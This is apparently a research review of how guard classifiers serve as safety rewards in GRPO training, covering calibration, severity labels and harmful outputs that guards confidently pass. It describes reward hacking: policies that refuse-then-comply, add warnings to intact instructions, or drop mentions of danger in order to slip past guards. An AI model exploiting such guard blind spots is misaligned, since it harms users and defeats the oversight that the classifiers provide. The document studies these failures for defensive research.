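Liu and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce Llama Guard 3's average expected calibration error on responses from 24.0% to 22.0%. With a temperature of 2, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.10 becomes 0.25. No probability crosses 0.5 at any temperature, so every two-way verdict stays the same, and a policy trained on the binary reward would get the same rewards before and after the correction. To change a binary reward, a developer has to move the threshold or use a correction that shifts the scores towards one label.

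A probability reward behaves differently because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a judge's errors add the same amount to every harm probability in a group, or multiply them all by the same positive number, the advantages stay the same, so the policy learns from the order and relative spacing of the scores. The small constant GRPO adds to the denominator makes a negligible difference unless the rewards are nearly equal.

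Temperature scaling keeps the order but changes the spacing. Take a group with six harm probabilities of 0.01, one of 0.10 and one of 0.90:

| Harm probability | Advantage | Harm probability with T = 2 | Advantage with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (six responses) | +0.42 | 0.09 | +0.47 |
| 0.10 | +0.11 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| 0.90 | −2.63 | 0.75 | −2.57 |

The verdicts are the same in both versions, with seven responses safe and one unsafe, but the response at 0.10 changes from slightly encouraged to slightly discouraged. A developer cannot tell from an improvement in average calibration which of these two signals is better for training.

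A more basic problem is that accuracy, F1 and ECE pool responses to many prompts, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. In a test where half the prompts produce harmful responses 80% of the time and the other half 20%, a judge could read only the prompt and give every response a harm probability of 0.8 or 0.2 accordingly. It would have an accuracy of 80%, an F1 of 0.80 and an ECE of zero, but it would be useless as a reward because all eight responses in each group would get the same score.

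Real guards show a milder form of this behaviour. Liu and colleagues paired 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts with a response of a single space. A space cannot be harmful, but Llama Guard 3 gave it an average probability of being safe of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. With a binary reward, this bias could push all the responses to a harmful prompt below the threshold, including the harmless ones, and leave the group without a signal. With a probability reward, the part of the bias that affects all eight responses equally would cancel out.

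The most useful statistic would be how often a guard ranks a harmful response above a harmless one to the same prompt. None of the studies discussed here reports it, for either reasoning traces or answers.

Absolute calibration matters when a reward has several parts. If a developer adds a helpfulness score to the safety probability, a guard whose probabilities fall in a narrow range will have less influence on the total. Calibration also matters across prompts under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so groups with closely spaced scores produce smaller updates.

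### Scoring the trace, the answer or both

When the guard scores only the answer, it judges text similar to its training data. Wang and colleagues took this approach with Qwen3Guard, and the self-play study did so with WildGuard. But the reward then doesn't penalize harmful detail in the trace, which users can often see. Li and colleagues note that almost all providers of reasoning models show the traces, and anyone who runs an open model can read them. An answer-only reward may still improve traces, since a harmful trace is more likely to lead to a harmful answer, but the policy can also earn the full reward by refusing at the end of a dangerous trace.

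Developers can instead give the judge the whole output and ask for one verdict. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAVeR²* that a single signal for both the reasoning and the answer encourages reward hacking and no longer reflects how safe the model is. They trained three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on a single safety signal, using GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that usually estimates expected rewards with a separate network. They tested the models on Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that scores answers and reasoning separately. Each cell gives the answer score followed by the reasoning score, in percent. Higher scores are better.

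| Model | Before training | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.00 / 11.00 | 93.00 / 26.62 | 94.75 / 23.38 |
| 7 billion | 71.75 / 24.62 | 98.75 / 27.25 | 97.38 / 46.00 |
| 14 billion | 85.12 / 38.38 | 99.88 / 40.88 | 98.25 / 12.25 |

With GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model gave almost perfectly safe answers, but its reasoning score rose by less than three points. A developer who checked only the answers would have missed how little the reasoning score improved. But a low score does not necessarily mean that the trace contains harmful instructions, since reasoning can also score low because it overlooks the danger in a request.

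The cause is less clear. With the same kind of signal, PPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning score by 21 points and lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's by 26. The single signal therefore did not reliably control the reasoning, but the algorithm or chance also had a large effect. Sun and colleagues' method, which grades several aspects of the output separately, reached reasoning scores of 77.92 and 76.25 on the two larger models but 30.63 on the smallest, only four points above GRPO. The method also changed the training data and how the updates were combined, so its results cannot be attributed to separate grading alone.

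The Qwen team's guard-only reward is a compromise between these designs. It requires separate Safe verdicts on the trace and the answer, so a clean refusal in the answer can't cause the guard to miss a harmful trace. But the policy loses its reward if either check raises a false alarm, and the check on the trace is probably less accurate than the check on the answer.

Those false alarms could have more influence as training succeeds. Once nearly all answers are safe, most of the remaining differences within a group come from the verdicts on the traces. If the guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless traces and its errors are independent, 34% of groups with eight harmless responses will contain at least one false alarm. When there is exactly one, that response gets the same large penalty as a truly harmful one.

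Random false alarms would mostly slow training, because their effects cancel out over many groups, but systematic ones would change what the policy learns. If the guard tends to flag reasoning traces that name a danger in order to reject it, the policy can get more reward by not mentioning the danger, even when recognising it would have led to a better answer.

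## What does a safe/unsafe label miss about degrees of harm?

A safe/unsafe label gives the reward only two values, even if the guard applies its policy perfectly. A reply that hints at a crime and one that plans it step by step may both earn 0. With a more tolerant guard, the hint may earn as much as a refusal. The result depends on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which differs considerably across guards and datasets.

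### One request, four replies

Suppose a user asks how to get into a former partner's email account, and the policy writes eight responses, two of each kind in the table below. A strict guard labels only the two refusals safe, while a loose guard labels only the two detailed plans unsafe. The advantages are taken from the earlier table, for groups with two and six safe responses respectively.

| Reply | Strict guard: reward | Strict guard: advantage | Loose guard: reward | Loose guard: advantage |
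|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines, and suggests lawful ways to settle the dispute | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Explains in general terms why accounts are vulnerable and how owners protect them | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Encourages the break-in and suggests deceiving the partner, but gives no method | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Gives a detailed plan | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

Under the strict guard, the policy gets no extra reward for replacing a detailed plan with a vague suggestion, or a vague suggestion with a factual answer. Only a refusal gets a higher reward, so GRPO discourages the factual answer as much as the plan. If a group contains no refusal, all its responses get the same reward, so it provides no training signal.

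If a loose guard flags plans for a break-in but labels vague encouragement safe, the policy learns only to stop writing plans. GRPO reinforces the encouragement as strongly as a refusal with good advice, because both get the same reward.

Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four replies would give advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so a safer reply would always get a higher advantage. But someone would have to decide whether the steps between replies are equally large, and whether the refusal should score higher than the factual answer.

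### How guards respond to milder harm

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how often several guard models flag responses at different levels of harm. It defines a safe level and four levels of harm for each of 11 topics. For invasions of privacy, level 1 covers discussion, level 2 general instructions, level 3 detailed instructions and level 4 instructions that a reader can act on directly. The levels also depend on the apparent intention behind the response, the attitude it expresses towards the harm and how many people it could affect. People checked the levels of the 988 responses in the test set. The table gives the percentage of responses at each level that each model flagged as unsafe.

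| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

All five guards pass most level 1 responses, so a policy trained on their verdicts would seldom lose reward for those responses. At level 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each flag about half, so replies of similar severity can get opposite rewards. Llama Guard 3 also passes a quarter of the worst responses, and WildGuard passes a sixth.

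Both also flagged slightly fewer responses at level 4 than at level 3. Yin and colleagues suspect that WildGuard's training data consist mostly of responses at these two levels. That would explain why it does worse on milder harm, but not the drop at level 4, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Labeling a level 1 response safe isn't necessarily a mistake. Yin and colleagues left level 1 responses out of the safe/unsafe training data for their own guard, BingoGuard, because including them hurt its scores on other benchmarks. They think other policies treat such responses as safe.

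### Why the probability of "unsafe" is not a severity score

A probability reward can take any value between 0 and 1, so it may look like a measure of severity. What it measures is the guard's confidence in a label. During training, the standard loss for a text labelled "unsafe" is −log p, where p is the guard's probability of "unsafe", and the loss for a text labelled "safe" is −log(1 − p). If labellers would call a share q of similar texts unsafe, the average loss is

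$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when p equals q. The formula doesn't include the severity of the harm, so a mild violation that every labeller recognises pushes p towards 1 just as a severe one does.

Suppose nearly all labellers would call a crude insult unsafe, but only 60% would recognise a dangerous procedure written in the tone of a textbook as harmful. An ideal guard would give the insult a probability of being unsafe of about 0.99 and the procedure 0.60. If the reward is one minus that probability, the insult would earn about 0.01 and the procedure 0.40, so the far more dangerous text would earn more.

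Yin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's average probability of "unsafe" was above 0.9 at all four levels of harm and did not rise steadily with severity. They conclude that the probability is only weakly correlated with severity. But the averages probably cover only the responses that Llama Guard 3 flagged. It flagged 10.2% of level 1 responses, so if it flags a response when the probability is above one half, the average over all level 1 responses could not exceed about 0.55.

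If so, the average over all level 3 responses was at least 0.70, well above the maximum for level 1. Llama Guard 3's probability would then partly track severity, mainly because the model often labels mildly harmful responses safe. Among the responses it flags, the probability is little help in telling which are worse.

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, and *BingoGuard* reports how often guards' probabilities rank such responses differently from their severity levels. Among the 279 test requests with more than one response, this happened for 56 (20%) with Llama Guard 3, 70 (25%) with MD-Judge and 80 (29%) with the BingoGuard model. Llama Guard 3's ranking is accurate enough to be useful as a reward, but it is far from reliable.

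BingoGuard made the most ordering errors even though it was also trained to predict the severity level as a separate task. It did that task well, with an average F1 of 78.4, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o given five examples. Training it to predict the level apparently did not make its probability of "unsafe" a measure of severity. A developer who wants the reward to reflect severity should use the guard's predicted level instead of that probability.

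### Strict and loose datasets

Datasets also disagree about what is unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the precision and recall of several guards and finds that WildGuard fits Aegis, a set of labelled prompts, but is too strict for OpenAI's moderation set, where it flags too many prompts that OpenAI's labellers considered acceptable. The report's F1 scores for prompts, in percent, show how the ranking of guards changes between datasets.

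| Guard | Aegis | OpenAI moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 76.0 | 81.3 |

WildGuard scores 18 points higher than Llama Guard 3 on Aegis but 7 points lower on the OpenAI set. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, Controversial, which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Switching modes alone changes its score by more than 12 points on each set.

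The Qwen team defines Controversial text as text whose harmfulness depends on context, or that some applications would judge differently. To find examples, the team split its training data into two halves and trained two guards on each half. The guards in each pair were trained with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one more permissive. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't been trained on, and the team marked text as Controversial where the two guards disagreed. The team later used a larger model to help clean up the labels.

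This procedure finds text near the boundary between safe and unsafe, although the Qwen team calls its three labels severity levels. The middle label, Controversial, can apply to mild rudeness or to a dangerous explanation that one of the two guards fails to flag. Like a probability near one half, it therefore doesn't show how harmful the text is.

The label makes the guard more adaptable. The Qwen team compared versions of its 4-billion-parameter guard trained with and without the label, and the table gives their F1 scores in percent.

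| Test | Two labels | With Controversial, strict | With Controversial, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation prompts | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis prompts | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| SafeRLHF responses | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| WildGuardTest responses | 76.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| XSTest responses | 93.7 | 91.6 | 93.7 |

The better of the two modes matches or beats the two-label guard on all six of these tests. This comparison favours the new label because it counts only the better of two scores on each test, but the ten-point advantage on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set is too large to come from that alone.

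The choice of mode matters less for responses, where the largest gap between modes is 6.8 points, than for prompts, where it is 15.6. The Qwen team suggests that risky prompts are labeled unsafe in some datasets but allowed in others, on the expectation that the model will respond safely. Most safety rewards score responses, which limits the problem. A reward that also depends on whether the prompt is harmful, like the one in the self-play study, is subject to the larger disagreement over prompts.

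### Llama Guard 3's score of 45.2

In the Qwen team's tests, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of only 45.2 on SafeRLHF responses, while the best guard reaches 70.5. Other teams' results on data of the same name make this score hard to interpret, so it may not mean that Llama Guard 3 misses a lot of harm. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same guards.

| Team | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
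|---|---|---|
| Qwen team | 45.2 | 64.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | 53.7 | 64.2 |
| Ding and colleagues | 89.5 | 92.7 |

The first two teams report identical scores for WildGuard, so they probably used the same responses and labels. Their scores for Llama Guard 3 still differ by 8.5 points, perhaps because they gave it different instructions. Ding and colleagues report much higher scores for both guards, which suggests they used a different selection of responses or different labels.

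Differences in policy may explain some of the remaining gap. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the dataset with 19 harm categories. These include insults and mental manipulation, neither of which has its own category in Meta's list of 14. The first Llama Guard had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.59 on this data, so it was usually right when it flagged a response but missed about two fifths of those labelled harmful. A guard with a narrower policy would show this pattern, but so would one that fails to recognise subtle harm.

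A looser boundary alone doesn't seem to explain Llama Guard 3's lower score. Switching the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode lowers its score on the Qwen team's SafeRLHF test from 70.5 to 64.2, a quarter of its 25-point lead over Llama Guard 3. The published scores don't show how much of the rest comes from differences in policy and how much from errors. Llama Guard accepts a custom list of harms, so a more direct test would be to give it the dataset's own categories and measure how much of the gap closes.

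### The same responses under three boundaries

Ding and colleagues tested guards on the same responses under three standards for what counts as safe. People checked and corrected model-generated labels for 2,000 responses, sorting them into five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Under the strict standard, only benign responses are safe. The moderate standard also allows low-severity responses, and the loose standard also allows moderate-severity ones. Ding and colleagues chose a new probability threshold for each guard and standard, using separate data. The table gives F1 in percent, with a column for a guard that flags every response.

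| Standard | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 66.7 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 66.7 |
| Moderate | 70.5 | 54.5 | 81.2 | 54.5 |
| Loose | 69.7 | 74.6 | 79.5 | 40.0 |

The last column follows from the mix of responses in the test. Half are benign and the other four tiers are equally common, so the unsafe share is 50%, 37.5% or 25%, depending on whether four, three or two tiers count as unsafe. If that share is s, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2s/(1 + s).

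Under the strict standard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard get the same scores as they would by flagging every response. The search evidently found no better threshold. This suggests that their probabilities do little to separate benign responses from mildly harmful ones, in which case changing the threshold cannot fix the problem.

WildGuard's moderate score, by contrast, must result from the procedure picking a poor threshold. The score again equals the score for flagging everything, but the threshold chosen for the loose standard would have scored at least 56.8 here, whatever the exact mix of correct and incorrect flags. WildGuard is therefore probably less erratic than the table suggests.

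### Graded labels and graded rewards

Severity can mean how much damage a kind of harm does or how much a particular response contributes to it. Ji and colleagues mainly use the first meaning. Minor harm is brief and affects individuals, who recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and requires national or international resources. The levels in *BingoGuard* depend more on how detailed and usable the response is.

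Grading how much a response helps the user cause damage is more useful for GRPO than grading the potential damage itself. All the responses in a group answer the same prompt, so they mostly concern the same potential damage but differ in how much they help the user cause it.

Ji and colleagues have severity labels for 265,000 question-answer pairs, but for reinforcement learning they instead used a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is. They trained it on safe/unsafe labels and on comparisons in which annotators chose the more harmful of two responses. Its scores closely tracked people's safety grades, and its zero point fell near the line those people drew between safe and unsafe. Comparisons can therefore make a score reflect degrees of harm without anyone defining severity levels.

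Several training studies from 2026 do use graded rewards:

- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, give 1 for Qwen3Guard's Safe label, ½ for Controversial and 0 for Unsafe. They train a small model to write a safety instruction that goes in front of a user's prompt, and Qwen3Guard scores the main model's response.
- Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, have Qwen3-32B rate responses on a five-point scale. For safety prompts, the rating combines safety and helpfulness.
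- *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) describes a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of harmful tokens and stops growing when the response turns back to safety.

The five-point grades from Claude Opus in Latif and colleagues' study of VibeThinker-3B also belong here.

These rewards measure different things. A combined rating of safety and helpfulness could give the same middle score to a safe but useless answer and a helpful but slightly risky one. Counting harmful tokens measures the length of the harmful text, so one precise harmful sentence could receive a smaller penalty than a page of vague threats.

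In the three-level reward, the exact value of ½ for Controversial matters only when a group contains all three labels. If a group contains only Controversial and Unsafe responses, GRPO's normalization gives them the same advantages as Safe and Unsafe responses in the same proportions. The middle level still helps in such a group, which would provide no signal if Controversial counted as unsafe. In a group with six Safe responses, one Controversial and one Unsafe, the advantages are +0.54, −0.90 and −2.33. If Controversial counted as unsafe, the last two responses would both get −1.73.

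None of these studies trains the same policy twice, once with severity grades and once with those grades reduced to two values. Zhao and colleagues, for example, vary the model that enters reinforcement learning and keep the reward the same. They also evaluate with a yes-or-no judge, even on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that has a graded score. Lee and colleagues compare a judge's probability, which is not a severity grade, with a binary version of the same judge, and find that the binary version reduces successful attacks less.

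The closest controlled evidence on severity comes from training a guard. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a guard on several kinds of label and averaged its F1 for responses over their three standards. The guard scored 64.6 with safe/unsafe labels, 58.5 with random scores that were low for safe text and high for unsafe text, and 75.3 with scores from a language model that followed a severity rubric. The gain came from the information about severity, since a continuous scale alone made the guard worse. The comparison somewhat favours the rubric scores, because the test's tiers follow the same rubric. It also doesn't show whether a policy would learn better behaviour from such a guard.

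### The case for two labels

A binary label asks less of the people and models that assign it. The moderation model that Ji and colleagues trained was 93% accurate on safe versus unsafe and 85% accurate on severity, and it found only 47% of the minor harms. In Ding and colleagues' study, the best of three language models agreed with human annotators on 63.2% of responses, and GPT-5 agreed on 52.8%. By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues had three models repeat GPT-4.1-mini's safety verdicts on a sample of 500 prompts, they agreed on about 98%. (These studies used different data, and the last one compared models with another model instead of with people.)

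Human annotators may not find it much harder to grade severity than to label responses safe or unsafe. Yin and colleagues had at least three people grade the severity of each of 200 responses and measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They describe this as comparable to earlier results for binary safety labels. Agreement was 0.67 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, so many disagreements were probably between neighbouring levels.

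Even a small disagreement can affect training, because GRPO's normalization magnifies small differences in reward. If a judge wrongly rates one of eight equally harmful responses one harm level above the rest, that response gets the same penalty as a detailed harmful plan would get in a group with seven refusals. With a binary reward, the error has no effect unless the safe/unsafe boundary lies between the two levels.

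Binary labels also suit content that a developer prohibits outright, such as instructions for weapons that could kill large numbers of people. A graded reward gives the policy partial credit for a less harmful version. Under the rubric in *BingoGuard*, for instance, a warning about the harm can lower a response's severity, so a policy trained on such grades might learn to add warnings and leave the instructions intact.

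This incentive would remain even if every prohibited response scored below every permitted one, because when all eight responses in a group are prohibited, GRPO still reinforces the ones that score higher.

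## Which harmful outputs survive training because the guard passes them?

When developers use a classifier to make a model safer, the classifier's mistakes tend to make up a larger share of what remains. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind found this for false alarms in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), which predates guard classifiers. They filtered both the training data and the output of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic fell from 87% to 8%, according to Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments. Human raters agreed that the methods made the model less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, the raters judged that most of the continuations that still had high toxicity scores were harmless. In one version of the model, 30% of the continuations with toxicity scores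 above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Training with a safety reward can also leave misses, which are harmful responses that the classifier passes. Misses are harder to notice than false alarms because nothing flags them, and the policy gets almost as much reward for them as for a refusal.

### Confident misses before training

Lee and colleagues counted the harmful responses that the guard passed before and during training with Jev. They set a confidence threshold of 0.93, called the gate, above which a developer would accept the guard's verdict without a second check. A confident miss is therefore a harmful response to which the guard assigns a harm probability below 0.07. If the reward is one minus the harm probability, such a response receives more than 0.93 out of 1.

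Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses in WildGuardTest (11%) and did not confidently flag any of the 1,342 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made similar errors when their gates were set to leave the same share of responses undecided as Jev's. Llama Guard 3 had 29 confident misses and 4 confident false alarms, and WildGuard had 33 confident misses and 1 confident false alarm. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a multi-domain benchmark, also reports much higher precision than recall for guard models, so misses are a common weakness.

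These counts describe a fixed set of responses. Training could make confident misses rarer, because a policy that learns to refuse produces less harm of every kind. It could also make them more common, because the reward hardly discourages them.

### The share and the amount of passed harm

To tell these outcomes apart, Lee and colleagues used two rates, each of which relies on a reference judge to decide which responses are harmful:

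$$\text{gate-pass rate} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{harmful responses}}, \qquad \text{passed-harm rate} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all responses to harmful prompts}}$$

The gate-pass rate is the share of the harm that gets past the judge, and the passed-harm rate is how much harm gets past it. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in one of the Llama runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. The table scales that run to 10,000 responses to harmful prompts in each period.

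| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1,030 | 300 | −71% |
| Flagged by Jev or left uncertain | 882 | 246 | −72% |
| Confidently passed by Jev | 148 | 54 | −64% |
| Gate-pass rate | 14% | 18% | +4 points |
| Passed-harm rate | 1.48% | 0.54% | −0.94 points |

The harmful output that Jev passed fell by almost two thirds. Its share of all harmful output rose only because the harmful output that Jev blocked fell slightly faster. A developer who saw only the gate-pass rate might wrongly conclude that the policy was learning to get harm past Jev. Lee and colleagues call this pattern "concentration" and use "escape" for a statistically significant rise in the passed-harm rate.

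Their reference judges were the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, with only its Unsafe label counting as harmful, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

### Passed harm under Jev's probability reward

Lee and colleagues trained two non-reasoning models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the runs with their main training settings, two per row, and compares the same two periods as before, in percentages of all responses to harmful prompts. The rows marked "with helpfulness" add a score for useful answers to harmless prompts.

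| Reward | Policy | Harmful, by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | Llama | 10.3 → 3.0; 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.48 → 0.54; 1.74 → 1.30 | 0.70 → 0.44; 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Same, with helpfulness | Llama | 7.7 → 3.0; 13.2 → 1.7 | 1.25 → 0.47; 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41; 0.84 → 0.45 |
| Jev's probability | Qwen | 13.6 → 4.5; 13.0 → 3.7 | 1.62 → 1.19; 1.14 → 0.45 | 0.97 → 0.56; 1.43 → 0.45 |
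| Same, with helpfulness | Qwen | 12.5 → 2.5; 14.1 → 1.3 | 1.34 → 0.42; 1.02 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.45; 1.16 → 0.42 |
| Jev, cut to 0 or 1 | Llama | 17.1 → 16.5; 19.5 → 12.4 | 2.41 → 3.93; 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.42 → 1.98; 1.49 → 2.16 |
| WildGuard's probability | Llama | 8.8 → 0.4; 10.1 → 0.6 | 0.27 → 0.21; 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01; 1.18 → 1.54 |

Three more Llama runs used Jev's probability as the reward, with weaker or stronger optimisation. Including these, the harm that Jev passed fell in all 11 runs with this reward according to Qwen3Guard, significantly in seven, and in ten according to gpt-oss. The gate-pass rate mostly rose, so these runs concentrated the remaining harm in outputs that Jev passed, without increasing the amount of harm it passed.

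The benchmark results are consistent with this. Without the helpfulness score, HarmBench attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against the original Llama, and 4.0% and 15.3% of the time against the two trained versions. For Qwen, the rate fell from 24.0% to 5.3% and 4.7%.

Harmful responses that passed the guard became less common, even though each still earned a reward of more than 0.93. Part of the reason must be that the policies learned to refuse harmful prompts in general, but GRPO's normalization probably helped too. In a group with six refusals at a harm probability of 0 and two harmful answers at 0.05, Jev confidently passes all eight. The probability reward still gives the refusals an advantage of +0.58 and the harmful answers −1.73, the same as if Jev had flagged the harmful answers.

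This correction disappears when the group also contains blatant harm. If the judge scores three refusals at 0, three harmful answers at 0.05 and two at 0.90, the advantages are +0.64, +0.51 and −1.73. GRPO then reinforces the harmful answers scored at 0.05 almost as strongly as the refusals. On this account, a probability reward starts to remove confident misses from a prompt's responses only after more obvious harm has become rare, and only if the judge scores those misses slightly worse than a refusal. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

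### Why the binary reward did worse

Under the binary reward, every response with a harm probability below 0.5 earns 1. In the first example above, all eight responses get the same reward, so the group provides no signal. In the second, the refusals and the passed answers both get +0.58. A binary reward therefore never favours a refusal over a harmful answer that the judge passes.

The two runs with this reward are consistent with that arithmetic. Passed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, rose from 2.41% to 3.93% in one run and from 2.00% to 3.74% in the other. These were the only significant increases across all harmful prompts in any run by that measure. The gpt-oss figures also rose. But HarmBench attack success fell from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%, so a team that relied on this benchmark would have approved both models.

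The passed-harm rate also leaves out some harmful responses that the binary reward accepts. A harmful response with a harm probability of 0.3 earns full reward, but it does not count as a confident miss because Jev's confidence that it is safe is only 0.7. Such responses may help explain why the total share of harmful responses fell only from 17.1% to 16.5% in the first run. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of these responses there were.

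They later divided the prompts by subject and found that the rise was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts. Passed harm on these prompts increased by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points in the two runs, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. But most of the overall increase came from the other prompts, so the results don't show that only health advice got worse. Health prompts were about a tenth of the harmful prompts and account for roughly 0.5 of the 1.5-point rise in the first run and 0.7 of the 1.7-point rise in the second. The change per prompt on the others was too small to distinguish from chance.

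The health result is also fragile because each run had fewer than 60 harmful health prompts in its early period, and gpt-oss's judgments showed no significant change on them.

The binary reward may also have increased the harmful outputs that pass the guard indirectly, by leaving more influence to the separate reward for not refusing harmless prompts. Llama refused 8.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest before training, and 4.8% and 2.8% afterwards. A policy that refuses less may also answer more harmful questions, especially those that resemble ordinary ones, as many health questions do. More harmful outputs would then pass even if the policy had learned nothing specific about Jev's weaknesses.

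Runs with yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o mini only partly test whether the two-valued form was responsible. In the two Llama runs, the rate of harmful responses that Jev would have confidently passed rose from 1.67% to 2.71% and from 2.17% to 2.60%, but neither change was significant. In both Qwen runs, it fell slightly. GPT-4o mini is also not very independent of Jev, since the two gave the same verdict on 97% to 98% of the responses about which Jev was confident.

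The evidence that training with a binary reward produces more harmful outputs that the judge passes comes from one commercial judge and two runs of one policy. Lee and colleagues did not train Qwen with Jev's binary reward, or any policy with an open guard's binary reward. Their result is a good reason to measure these outputs when training on the binary labels of Llama Guard or WildGuard, but it does not show that those guards would have the same effect.

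### Refusals that turn into answers

With Qwen3Guard as the reference judge, the runs with WildGuard's probability reward look the most successful in the table. Harmful responses fell from 8.8% to 0.4% and from 10.1% to 0.6%, and passed harm stayed low. HarmBench attack success fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3%.

According to gpt-oss, however, passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, which was significant, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, which was not. Most of the responses behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such late responses Unsafe. (The gate for WildGuard was 0.99, stricter than Jev's, so the amounts in the table are not directly comparable between the two judges.)

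Results from StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own trained grader, give some support to gpt-oss's judgments. The policies' average harm score, where higher is worse, rose from 0.018 before training to 0.046 and 0.031 afterwards. Nobody checked the responses by hand, so gpt-oss may have misclassified many of them.

Even if gpt-oss was right, the policy had become safer overall. Dividing the passed-harm rate by the gate-pass rate gives the total share of harmful responses, which fell from about 9.8% to 3.0% in the first run and from 13.6% to 2.6% in the second. But WildGuard confidently passed a growing share of the harm that remained, from about 10% early in the first run to 66% later. If a company used WildGuard both to train a model and to filter its output, the filter would miss most of the remaining harm.

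Feng and colleagues found that WildGuard and several other guards had learned to treat refusal language as evidence of safety, even when the rest of a response was harmful. WildGuard's training data may be the cause, since every refusal of a harmful prompt in it is labeled "unharmful". Guards trained on a dataset with a wider variety of safe replies had much less of this problem.

Responses that start safe and then turn harmful are also rare in training data. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small guard that judges a response as a chatbot writes it. In its first training set, only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses contained any safe text before the harm began. A guard can do well on such data by judging the prompt or the opening and largely ignoring the rest, and the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 largely did this. When given a safe and an unsafe response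 to the same prompt, it judged both correctly in only 13.9% of cases. The errors its developers set out to correct included misjudging responses that refuse and then comply.

Given these examples, a data problem is the most likely explanation for the WildGuard runs, though Lee and colleagues did not test this. They used Llama Guard 3 only on fixed responses, so its effect as a reward is unknown.

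### Errors that judges share

A reference judge can miss the same harm as the judge it is used to check, as Qwen3Guard did when it failed to detect the rise in the WildGuard run. Of Jev's 30 confident misses on WildGuardTest, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard 16. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be only three or four.

General-purpose language models don't necessarily differ more in their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared them with Jev and a similar open model on grading against written criteria. The general-purpose models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but were mostly wrong in the same places as Jev. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement that comes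 from higher accuracy.

The guards and Jev could have an overlap of 15 without having learned the same flaw, because some responses are harder to judge than others and competent judges tend to fail on the same ones. Wrong labels can also create overlap. If a human labeller wrongly calls a response harmful, three accurate judges will all appear to miss it. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors of one of their models, they attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors having two causes.

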